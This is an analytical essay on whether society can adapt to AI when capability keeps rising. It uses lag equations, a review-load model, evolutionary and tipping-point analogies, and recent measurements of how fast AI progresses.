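# Safety arguments that assume society adapts after one shock when change never stops

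## What the adaptation argument says and what it assumes

In AI safety and governance, the adaptation argument is the view that society will adjust to a new AI capability after it arrives. On this view, regulators write rules, defenders repair weak points, schools and firms form new habits, and the harm falls. Supporters can point to many dangerous technologies that became tolerable. But many versions are one-shock arguments, meaning that their conclusion follows only if capability stays roughly constant while society responds to the last change. AI capability has kept rising, so it matters which of these arguments still work when capability keeps changing.

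### Deaths on British roads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives pedestrian deaths and smoking in Britain as examples of a society adapting to a risk. The road record is fuller. Between 5,000 and 7,000 people died on the roads each year in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025). Drivers in the 1920s needed a paper licence but did not have to pass a test. The government abolished the speed limit in 1930 because hardly anyone obeyed it, then brought back a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas in 1934, after concern about pedestrian deaths. A measurable limit on drivers' blood alcohol came in 1967, compulsory front seatbelts in 1983, and 20-mile-per-hour zones around schools in the late 1990s.

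Pedestrian deaths fell from 2,118 in 1979 to 1,124 in 1994, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1996), and from 671 in 2004 to 409 in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*. The trend in all road deaths has been flatter since 2010, and although deaths dropped to 1,538 in 2025, the combined count of deaths and serious injuries rose by 4%, as the transport research organisation TRL (2026) noted. Slower cars do not explain the long decline. In a plain-language essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi credits crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits, safety campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving.

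### The argument in premises

Put generally, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A new capability arrives and comes into wide use.
2. Some of that use does harm, and people notice the harm and its cause.
3. Legislators, firms, professions and the public respond with rules, safer equipment and new habits.
4. The response brings the harm down to a level that society tolerates.

The conclusion is that society can let the next capability arrive and deal with its harms as they appear. All four premises are true of British roads. They do not yield the conclusion for AI without four more, which the picture of a single shock supplies silently:

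5. The target holds still: the demands that the capability places on society stay about the same during the response.
6. The response finishes before the next change.
7. Early harm is recoverable.
8. Lessons carry over from one capability to its successor.

Even the roads did not satisfy the assumption of a still target for the whole period. Between 1950 and 1966 the miles driven in Britain more than doubled and annual deaths rose by just over 50%, as Our World in Data reports. Total deaths are the product of two quantities:

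deaths = miles driven × deaths per mile

If traffic exactly doubled over those sixteen years and deaths rose by exactly half, traffic grew by about 4.4% a year while the death rate per mile fell by a little under 2% a year. Driving became safer per mile, but traffic grew fast enough that more people died. Total deaths began to fall after 1966 only because the rate per mile then fell faster than mileage rose. Someone who looked only at the death rate per mile in 1960 would have concluded that society had adapted successfully, even though total deaths were rising.

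Britain also had plenty of time. Front seatbelts became compulsory 49 years after the 30-mile-per-hour limit, and a seatbelt designed for the cars of 1983 still worked in the cars of 1993. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking also took decades, even after people widely understood the damage. AI has changed faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A capability can also place new demands on society without improving, because it gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about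 a tenth of that.

Recoverability is easy to overlook in the road case because no accident impaired Parliament's ability to pass the next safety law. Some AI risks may impair a government's ability to respond. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a major disruption to the labour market, which could produce mass dissatisfaction and political instability. The government would then face a harder problem than it did in the early stages of automation, perhaps with less capacity to deal with it.

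The argument also assumes that lessons carry over. Pedestrians' bodies were as fragile in 1990 as in 1930, so what people learned about the speed of cars in one decade held in the next. Lessons about AI may be hard to learn in the first place, because AI's role in causing a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than that of cigarettes. This weakens both the premise that people notice the harm and its cause and the premise that they can reuse what they learn.

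The historical record still has some value as evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which studies possible routes to catastrophe without predicting one, counts past adaptation as a substantial reason for caution about catastrophic forecasts. But the record establishes only that improvement is possible, not that safeguards will be adequate or arrive in time. The study also considers the gap between what current capability demands and what society has so far adapted to. If capability grows faster than society's capacity to control it, this gap can widen. If the two grow at the same pace, the gap stops widening, but any initial shortfall remains.

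### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". The definition covers changes in society and takes as fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They contrast adaptation with capability-modifying interventions, which change what developers build or who can use it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it to a few users first. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions, which limits warming, and building flood defences, which reduce the harm from the warming that still happens.

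The definition uses the words "holding fixed" so that an analyst can separate how much of a fall in harm came from society and how much came from changes to the technology. An economist does the same when asking how a tax affects demand with incomes held constant. A one-shock argument assumes that capability will actually stay fixed, which the definition does not predict.

Bernardi and colleagues have good reasons for wanting more adaptation. As training gets cheaper, the number of developers grows beyond what any government can or should supervise. Users can remove or bypass many of the models' safeguards. Restrictions also interfere with legitimate uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and medical researchers.

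The framework traces a capability through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular target, and AI can automate the writing.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state can make a credible threat of punishment.
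- Defence accepts that the criminal will try and lowers the chance of success. The company trains staff to recognise such messages, installs warning tools, and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy accepts that the criminal got in and limits the damage. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files cannot tell which to trust.

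These measures lose effectiveness at different speeds, which the framework does not make clear. Training staff to spot suspicious emails works only while the emails contain recognisable signs, which a better language model can remove. Requiring a second person's approval to open a sensitive file does not depend on how well the attacker writes, so it can outlast several generations of phishing emails. It will fail eventually, perhaps when an AI system can impersonate the approving colleague. Two defences that work equally well against this year's models may therefore last for very different lengths of time.

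Society chooses among such measures in a three-step cycle. First, it identifies, forecasts and assesses the risks, using information such as the computing power going into a training run, tests before release, data on how people use a system, and incident reports. Second, it looks for possible responses and weighs their cost and their effect on beneficial uses. Sometimes somebody has to invent the response, as engineers invented the airbag. Third, institutions put the chosen measures in place, check whether they work, and use the results in the next round of assessment. The cycle can start before any harm occurs. For instance, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack in anticipation of AI systems that find software vulnerabilities.

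Resilience here means a society's capacity to carry out this cycle repeatedly, though other writers use the word differently. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and judge current efforts to build it uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready a society is for advanced AI, describes a tension within the concept, since coping means preserving an existing system while adaptation and transformation can mean replacing it. This tension matters more when change continues. A town can recover from a flood because the river goes back down. If AI capability keeps rising, there may be no earlier state worth restoring, and a society that is excellent at recovery could keep rebuilding arrangements that the next models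 will make useless again.

Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as an ongoing process, not a response to a single shock. They call for "continual implementation" of the cycle and warn that rapid development may raise challenges faster than society can implement solutions, which would be worst where a harm is irreversible. They recommend staged release partly because it gives society time to adapt. They also say that adaptation does not replace capability-modifying measures and should not give developers free rein to take risks with deployment. They do not say how quickly society must complete the cycle for a given rate of AI progress, or what happens if it carries out every step competently but too slowly.

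### Cultural lag

The worry is about a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn named it "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He held that inventions first change the material conditions of life, and that laws, customs and institutions fit badly until they catch up. His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that the growth of machine industry had made compensation laws for injured workers necessary sometime between 1850 and 1870, but that the states had broadly adopted them only by about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. Ogburn expected invention to continue while society adjusted. He thought inventions accumulate roughly exponentially, since each one adds to the stock that later inventors can recombine. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan concluded from this, in a 1959 appreciation reprinted as the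 Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, that new lags will appear as old ones disappear. Critics attacked the hypothesis as subjective, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception, attributes its long survival to its letting social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. To say that a law came forty years late, someone must first decide when it was due. Claims about lag in AI policy share this weakness, but they are on firmer ground when they name a specific harm and a date by which a specific response would have prevented it. Legal scholars study a descendant of Ogburn's idea as the "pacing problem".

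### Four time profiles

How much a slow response matters depends on how AI capability rises over time. Four simple paths cover most of the arguments. In each, the rising quantity is the demand that AI places on society, and τ is an institution's response time, meaning the time it takes to close most of the gap to a fixed target.

| Profile | Demand on society | Position of an institution with response time τ |
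|---|---|---|
| One step | Jumps once, then stays level | Catches up and stays caught up |
| Staircase | Jumps by a similar amount every T years | Catches up between jumps if T is much longer than τ; otherwise meets each jump with the last response unfinished |
| Steady climb | Rises by the same amount every year | Always responds to a demand that has since grown |
| Acceleration | Rises by more each year than the year before | Has less and less time for each further increase of the same size |

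One-shock arguments belong to the first row. They also hold for a staircase if the shocks are far enough apart for society to adapt to each one. Suppose a legislature needs five years to deal with a new capability. If a major jump comes every twenty years, the legislature is caught up most of the time. If one comes every year, four more arrive before it has dealt with the first, which in practice is the same as continuous change.

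Nobody knows which profile the coming years will follow. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. An argument that depends on a plateau may turn out to be right, but the plateau is a premise that needs its own evidence.

A smooth line of benchmark scores does not by itself show that the demand on society is rising steadily, because the line's shape depends on the chart's scale. A quantity that doubles every year is a straight line on a logarithmic chart but a steepening curve on an ordinary one. The useful scale measures work that somebody has to do, such as the number of software flaws that defenders must repair in a month.

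The same series of models can also change different dangers in different ways. Helping a novice make a known pathogen is a fixed-capability threat, meaning that it depends on AI reaching a particular level of skill. Beyond that level, further gains in skill add little to the danger (though wider access may add a good deal), so defenders against the pathogen face a nearly fixed target. Defenders get no such pause from attacks that use the best available model, because those attacks can improve with each new model. Institutions also adapt at different speeds. A software company can issue a patch in days, while a legislature may take years to pass a statute, so jumps in capability that leave the company ample time to adapt between them can amount to continuous change for the legislature.

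## How a delayed response follows a moving target

One small equation is enough to compare the four time profiles. Let c be the demand that current AI capability places on society, and a the demand that society can already meet. Both need the same unit, such as the number of software flaws that defenders must repair in a month. The gap is then c − a. Suppose that an institution adapts faster the further behind it is:

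da/dt = (c − a)/τ

The left side is the speed of adaptation and τ is the response time. Engineers call this a first-order lag, and a thermometer in hot tea follows the same equation. If an institution's capacity is 30 flaws a month below the target and τ = 3 years, its monthly capacity initially grows by 10 flaws per year, then more slowly as the gap shrinks. Three years is an illustrative figure, but it is plausible for major legislation, which typically takes years according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

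### One jump, steady growth and compound growth

If demand jumps by an amount D and then holds still, the gap shrinks exponentially:

gap = D × e^(−t/τ)

With a response time of three years, 37% of the gap remains after three years, 14% after six and 5% after nine. The one-shock argument is correct here because even a slow institution eventually adapts, and a shorter response time only makes it adapt sooner.

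Now let demand rise by a fixed amount r every year. At first the gap is small, so the institution moves slowly and falls behind. As the gap widens the institution speeds up, until it adds capacity exactly as fast as demand rises. That happens when gap/τ = r, so

gap → r × τ

and the gap stays there. If demand rises by 10 flaws a month every year, defenders with a three-year response time end up 30 flaws a month short, permanently. They are always meeting the demand of three years ago. The climb does not have to be smooth: as long as demand never rises faster than r, the gap ends up no larger than rτ.

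Compound growth is harder on the institution. Let demand grow at a constant continuous rate g, so that it doubles every (ln 2)/g years, and suppose that society settles into meeting a constant share x of it. Then a = xc grows at rate g too, which means da/dt = gxc. The lag equation requires this to equal (c − xc)/τ. Cancelling c leaves gxτ = 1 − x, and therefore

a → c / (1 + gτ)

The gap is the remainder of c, so it grows at rate g as well, without limit. Society is behind by the time that has passed since demand stood at the level it can meet today, which works out at ln(1 + gτ)/g. With τ = 3 years:

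| Demand doubles every | Share of current demand met | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 49% | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 32% | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 14% | 0.95 |

These growth rates are illustrative. Society adapts even in the lower rows: when demand doubles yearly, so does capacity. If demand rises from 100 flaws a month to 3,200 in five years, capacity rises from 32 to about 1,040, and the shortfall grows from 68 to about 2,160.

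An accelerating path can be worse than any of these. Under hyperbolic growth, c = K/(T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and demand becomes infinite at date T. No real quantity does that, but the curve can describe growth until some limit stops it. Adaptation can never proceed faster than c/τ, so its total grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/(T − t). Demand grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), so a/c, the share of demand met, falls toward zero as T approaches. With a three-year response time, an institution that has followed the curve from the distant past meets 60% of demand three years before T, 39% one year before and 9% one month before.

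A single value of τ also combines several kinds of delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that acts in the physical world, separates observational, institutional and distributive lags. It proposes tracking them by how late reports arrive, how long institutions take to respond and how long distributional effects take to adjust. If demand climbs steadily, only the total lag matters, so three one-year lags in a row leave society as far behind as one three-year lag. But if demand doubles every year, society meets 21% of it with the three one-year lags and 32% with the single three-year lag. It meets only an eighth of current demand if a law has no effect for three years and then fully meets the demand that existed when drafting began.

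*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) models a delayed response with two numbers, the years before a law's rollout starts and the years the rollout takes to go from 10% to 90% coverage. But its scales for the spread of technology and for institutional coverage both stop at 1, so a late rollout can still catch up, as it can after a single shock.

### Delay, ratio and absolute gap

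When doubling speeds up from once a year to once every four months, society meets a smaller share of demand, but its defences are less than a year out of date instead of 1.6 years. Which of these measures matters depends on how the harm comes about.

A fixed-capability threat begins when AI reaches a certain level of skill and ends when society can handle that level, so the dangerous period lasts as long as the delay. In this model, faster growth shortens that period, and slowing demand from doubling every year to doubling every two years lengthens it from 1.6 to 2.1 years. This strange result depends on the assumption that an institution works proportionally faster under more pressure. If a vaccine needs three years of trials however urgent the need, the dangerous period is three years at any growth rate.

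The ratio matters when attackers pick flaws at random, because the unrepaired share is then the chance that a given attempt succeeds. The absolute gap matters when every unmet demand does some harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review in the age of generative AI, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI and halves its error rate through better screening. Its harmful approvals still rise by half. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When demand grows with the square of time, the absolute gap widens forever while the share of demand that society meets approaches 100%.

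Judging from these numbers whether society is safe requires specifying how much shortfall it can tolerate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that existing safeguards may have enough margin to absorb even a widening gap. Given a tolerance, the lag model limits how fast demand can safely grow. If society can tolerate an absolute gap of m, a steady climb is safe only while r is below m/τ. If it can tolerate leaving 20% of demand unmet, gτ must not exceed 0.25, so with a three-year response time demand may grow by no more than about 9% a year.

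The ratio depends only on the product gτ, so halving the response time helps exactly as much as halving the growth rate. If the target doubles every year, either change raises the share from 32% to 49%. *Leverage Points*, a summary of the systems theorist Donella Meadows's ideas, reports her view that slowing a system down gives more leverage than shortening its delays, because delays are often hard to change. Her view may be true of many institutions, but it does not follow from the equation.

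### Aiming at a forecast

So far the institution has aimed at today's demand. Suppose that it aims at some other target f:

da/dt = (f − a)/τ, with f = c + τ × dc/dt

If a equals c at any moment, the equation now gives da/dt = dc/dt, and the two move together from then on. Any gap left over from the past shrinks as e^(−t/τ), as it would if demand had stopped rising. When demand rises at a constant rate, this rule means building for the demand expected in τ years. With τ = 3, it means aiming for 3.1 times today's demand if demand doubles every year, and 7.2 times if it doubles every four months. A slow institution can therefore keep up with a moving target, provided it knows where the target is going and can persuade somebody to fund capacity that nobody needs yet.

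Forecast error limits this. If demand climbs by r a year and the institution expects a climb of r′, the gap settles at (r − r′) × τ. The size of the surprise has taken the place of the speed of change, and a long response time multiplies it. Under compound growth, with an expected rate g′, capacity settles at

a → c × (1 + g′τ) / (1 + gτ)

A regulator that plans for doubling every year but gets doubling every four months meets 43% of demand, which is still three times what it would have met by planning for present demand. If it plans for the faster rate and gets the slower one, it has 2.35 times the capacity it needs, which is hard to defend in a budget.

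An institution can also misjudge what kind of change is coming, and extra capacity may not fix that. Some rules require risk management only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this may make such thresholds less effective. A regulator could have predicted the growth of training runs perfectly and still have regulated the wrong quantity.

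*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) assumes that institutions cannot rely on any single forecast. It recommends rules that remain usable whether progress is slow, steady or fast, and permanent monitoring of AI capabilities. Monitoring can shorten the time an institution relies on a wrong forecast, though it does not improve the first one.

### Review load and reviewers

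In the lag equation, effort grows in proportion to the gap, so when demand compounds, capacity eventually compounds too. Naito drops this optimistic assumption and asks what happens if capacity grows by a fixed amount each year. Naito considers institutions that must review whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, now that AI makes submissions easy to write. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

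Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can do their job properly only while V × L ≤ C. The load W = V × L grows by a fraction q each year, which combines growth in the number of submissions with growth in the work per submission. Hiring and training add a fixed fraction b of the original capacity each year. So

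W = W₀(1 + q)^t and C = C₀(1 + bt)

The institution starts with some slack, s = C₀/W₀, greater than 1. Naito's proposition is that for any positive q the load exceeds capacity in finite time, however large s and b are. The moment of crossing, t*, satisfies

t* = [ln s + ln(1 + bt*)] / ln(1 + q)

The proof compares the logarithms of load and capacity. The logarithm of the load rises in a straight line, while that of capacity rises ever more slowly, so the load must eventually overtake capacity, and it can do so only once. Slack and hiring enter the formula only through logarithms, whereas the load's growth rate is in the denominator. If an office starts with twice the capacity it needs and its load grows by 30% a year, the load exceeds capacity after 2.6 years without hiring. Adding 10% of the original staff every year extends this to 3.9 years.

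Level interventions change capacity or load once and leave growth rates alone. With no hiring, multiplying capacity by κ therefore postpones the crossing by ln κ / ln(1 + q) years. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Permanently removing 95% of the load, which would be extremely hard to achieve, delays it by 11.4 years.

Another corollary, again with no hiring, is that lowering the load's growth rate from q to q′ multiplies the time left before the load overtakes capacity by ln(1 + q)/ln(1 + q′). A cut from 30% to 15% multiplies that time by about 1.9, and if the load stops growing before it overtakes capacity, it never will. In the last corollary, capacity also compounds, by a fraction h a year, so the load overtakes it only if q is greater than h.

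The proposition depends on how q compares with h. Naito treats AI assistance for reviewers as a level intervention, arguing that it raises their throughput by a bounded factor and that a person accountable for the result must still check the AI's work. If someone has to read every file, h can barely exceed the growth rate of the workforce. But if reviewing tools kept improving as fast as drafting tools, and institutions trusted them, h could match q and the proposition would no longer apply. The proposition does not establish which of these will happen.

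The argument's numbers don't describe any actual office either. Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity, and the 30% is only an example. The argument applies only where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a reviewer or organisation must answer for detected mistakes, and anyone may submit. It doesn't cover a hospital whose fixed staff check AI-assisted diagnoses, because the hospital controls its caseload. The argument would lose its force if people used generative AI less, if its capabilities stopped improving, or if machines could verify a growing share of submissions.

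Naito simulates a remedy that combines the two types of intervention. A limit on how much each verified person may submit reduces the load's growth rate. A longer wait for unusually burdensome submissions reduces its level, but this effect fades as applicants learn to game the rule. In 100,000 draws from assumed ranges, the median year in which load first exceeds capacity is year 5 if the institution only strengthens supervision and year 8 with the combined remedy. If the longer wait loses its effect within about six years, the combined remedy has no advantage in most draws. By year 20, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity in the median draw under every strategy, because the work per submission has kept growing. When Naito holds that work constant, the limit on submissions keeps load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

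### Evolution and the moving optimum

Biologists have studied delayed responses for decades, in populations rather than institutions. The optimum is the trait value that leaves the most offspring, such as the best date for a bird to lay its eggs. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) contrasts two situations. In the first, the optimum shifts suddenly, and the average trait then approaches the new value exponentially, like capacity after a single jump in demand. The population may shrink for a while, but it survives if it adapts quickly enough to start growing again before it dies out. Evolution can rescue it only if it was large to begin with and the shift did not leave it too badly adapted.

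A steadily moving optimum allows no such recovery period. The population falls behind until selection is strong enough to drag it along at the speed of the optimum, and then it follows at a constant distance. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives the formula that the biologists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande derived for this distance:

lag = k × V_S / V_G

Here k is the speed of the optimum, V_G is the heritable variation in the trait, and V_S is the width of the fitness curve, which is large when selection is weak. The expression is again rτ, with k as the rate r and V_S/V_G as the response time τ.

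Extinction adds a limit that the lag equation lacks. In the simplest version, a population at distance d from the optimum loses d²/(2V_S) from its growth rate. If it would grow at a rate r_max with its average trait at the optimum, growth stops when d reaches √(2 r_max V_S). Putting this distance into the lag formula gives the critical rate:

k_crit = V_G × √(2 r_max / V_S)

If the optimum moves faster than this, the population shrinks, and it gets no chance to catch up because the optimum never pauses. As the population shrinks, it also loses genetic variation, which makes it less able to adapt.

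Roques, Patout and colleagues (2020) analyzed other paths in *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments*. If the optimum moves in proportion to t^α with α below 1, the population eventually becomes as well adapted as it would be in a constant environment. If α is above 1, the loss of fitness grows without limit and adaptation fails. Fitness in this model falls with the square of the distance to the optimum, so the outcome depends on the absolute gap, not the ratio.

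Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals with an optimum that moved at a constant speed. They based most of the settings on data from natural populations. Half of the populations died out within 141 generations, and only 5.1% survived for 240,000 generations. They estimated the maximum sustainable speed at 2–4% of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, or less. The rule of thumb from earlier theory was about 10%. Their printed formula for the critical rate omits a factor of 2 under the square root. If they also calculated without it, correcting this would raise their theoretical median from 2.2% to 3.1%, which is still within their range.

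They warn that a population can change at a steady pace, and so appear to be tracking its environment, while falling further behind an optimum nobody has measured. A regulator that publishes more rules every year may be in the same position.

Phenotypic plasticity, an individual's ability to adjust to a cue, gives some organisms a rough substitute for foresight. Great tits, for example, lay earlier in a warm spring. Pagel and colleagues cite a model in which great tits could withstand warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with plasticity, but only 0.028°C without it. The larger figure assumes that plasticity carries no fitness penalty and keeps working in extreme conditions. Kopp and Matuszewski report that strong responses to unreliable cues tend to do harm, and Chevin and Bridle (2025) explain in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* that plasticity can follow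 fluctuations only as far as they are predictable. Institutions have much the same problem when they react strongly to a bad forecast.

### Rate-induced tipping

In the lag equation, the pull towards the target strengthens as the gap widens. That may not hold for a population far from its optimum. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, confirmed that if selection weakens at a distance, the population collapses abruptly once the environment changes too fast. A similar alteration gives the lag equation a critical rate of its own. Write G for the gap, and suppose that

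da/dt = (G/τ) × e^(−G/M)

For small gaps, this equation is almost the same as the original. But the speed of adaptation peaks at M/(eτ), when the gap equals M, and declines beyond that. An overloaded regulator whose experienced staff resign might behave this way. With τ = 3 years and M = 30 flaws a month, the peak is about 3.7 flaws a month per year. If demand climbs by 3 a year, the gap settles near 15. If demand climbs by 4 a year, which is faster than the peak, the gap never settles, and once it passes 30, the response slows as the gap widens. Under the original equation, the gap would settle at 12 for the same climb.

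Mathematicians call this phenomenon rate-induced tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) used a simple climate model to distinguish it from tipping at a critical level and tipping due to random noise. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) describes a system whose stable state shifts as outside conditions change. If the conditions are held fixed at any value, a system near the stable state returns to it. If they change slowly enough, the system keeps up with the moving state. Above a critical rate, it fails to keep up and can end up in a very different state, even though no condition has crossed a dangerous level. Peatland may behave like this, releasing its carbon suddenly when warming is fast enough. Some systems eventually return to the stable state after moving far from it, but others never do.

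A system can tip even when conditions change more slowly than it recovers from a disturbance, because a small change in conditions may move the stable state a long way. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* reports that slowing the change may not always prevent tipping, and that the systems it studied avoided tipping only when the rate fell to practically zero. A modest slowdown may therefore not be enough, because the critical rate, if there is one, may be far below the current rate.

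The results about populations and tipping are analogies when applied to AI and society. Nobody has measured an equivalent of V_G for a legislature or can convert 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation into laws per year. Biologists know a population is failing when its growth rate stays below zero, but people disagree about what would count as society failing to keep up. It is also unclear whether a society under pressure from AI has another stable state to tip into. Response time can also change while the target is moving. In large populations, sustained environmental change can raise genetic variation as much as fourfold, which speeds up adaptation, though Kopp and Matuszewski caution that the increase may come too late when change is fast. Institutions may also respond faster with practice.

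Institutions differ from these analogies most clearly in foresight and control. Great tits respond to a warm spring, but they cannot work out why springs are getting warmer and plan for the 2040s, as institutions can at least try to do. Institutions can also influence the target. In all the models of a moving optimum above, the population has no effect on the optimum, whereas a government can change c itself by restricting who uses an AI capability or how quickly developers release the next one. That influence can backfire. Naito expects that when an office limits the number of submissions, applicants will put more claims, pages and references into each one, increasing the work per file.

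## Whether AI capability change is continuous and whether it could stop

The lag models require an estimate of how the demand that AI places on society rises over time, but nobody measures that demand directly. Researchers instead measure what AI models can do and how cheaply, and their results conflict on whether progress has sped up.

### Measures of the pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for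 Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true size of this apparent jump could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement, and METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

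Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model that improves steadily will pass quickly through that range and appear to have made a sudden advance.

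Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score on it began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This estimate comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that the blogger started that year and still updates. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and found none in one of them, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Some of the acceleration may be confined to the kinds of task they did train for.

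The computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen more steadily. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data and got a much lower figure. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 1.9-fold a year. Either rate compounds. At sixfold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability halves every 4.6 months.

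The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that models gave the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and 17% a year at the new one.

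There are at least two reasons to doubt that this is a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the results of two years of research all arrived in one model around March 2026. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed progress, and the slope should fall back once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

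*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so capability was rising quickly while the loss curve was nearly flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

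Individual developers' records also differ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

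By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in October 2026. But in late November the head of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

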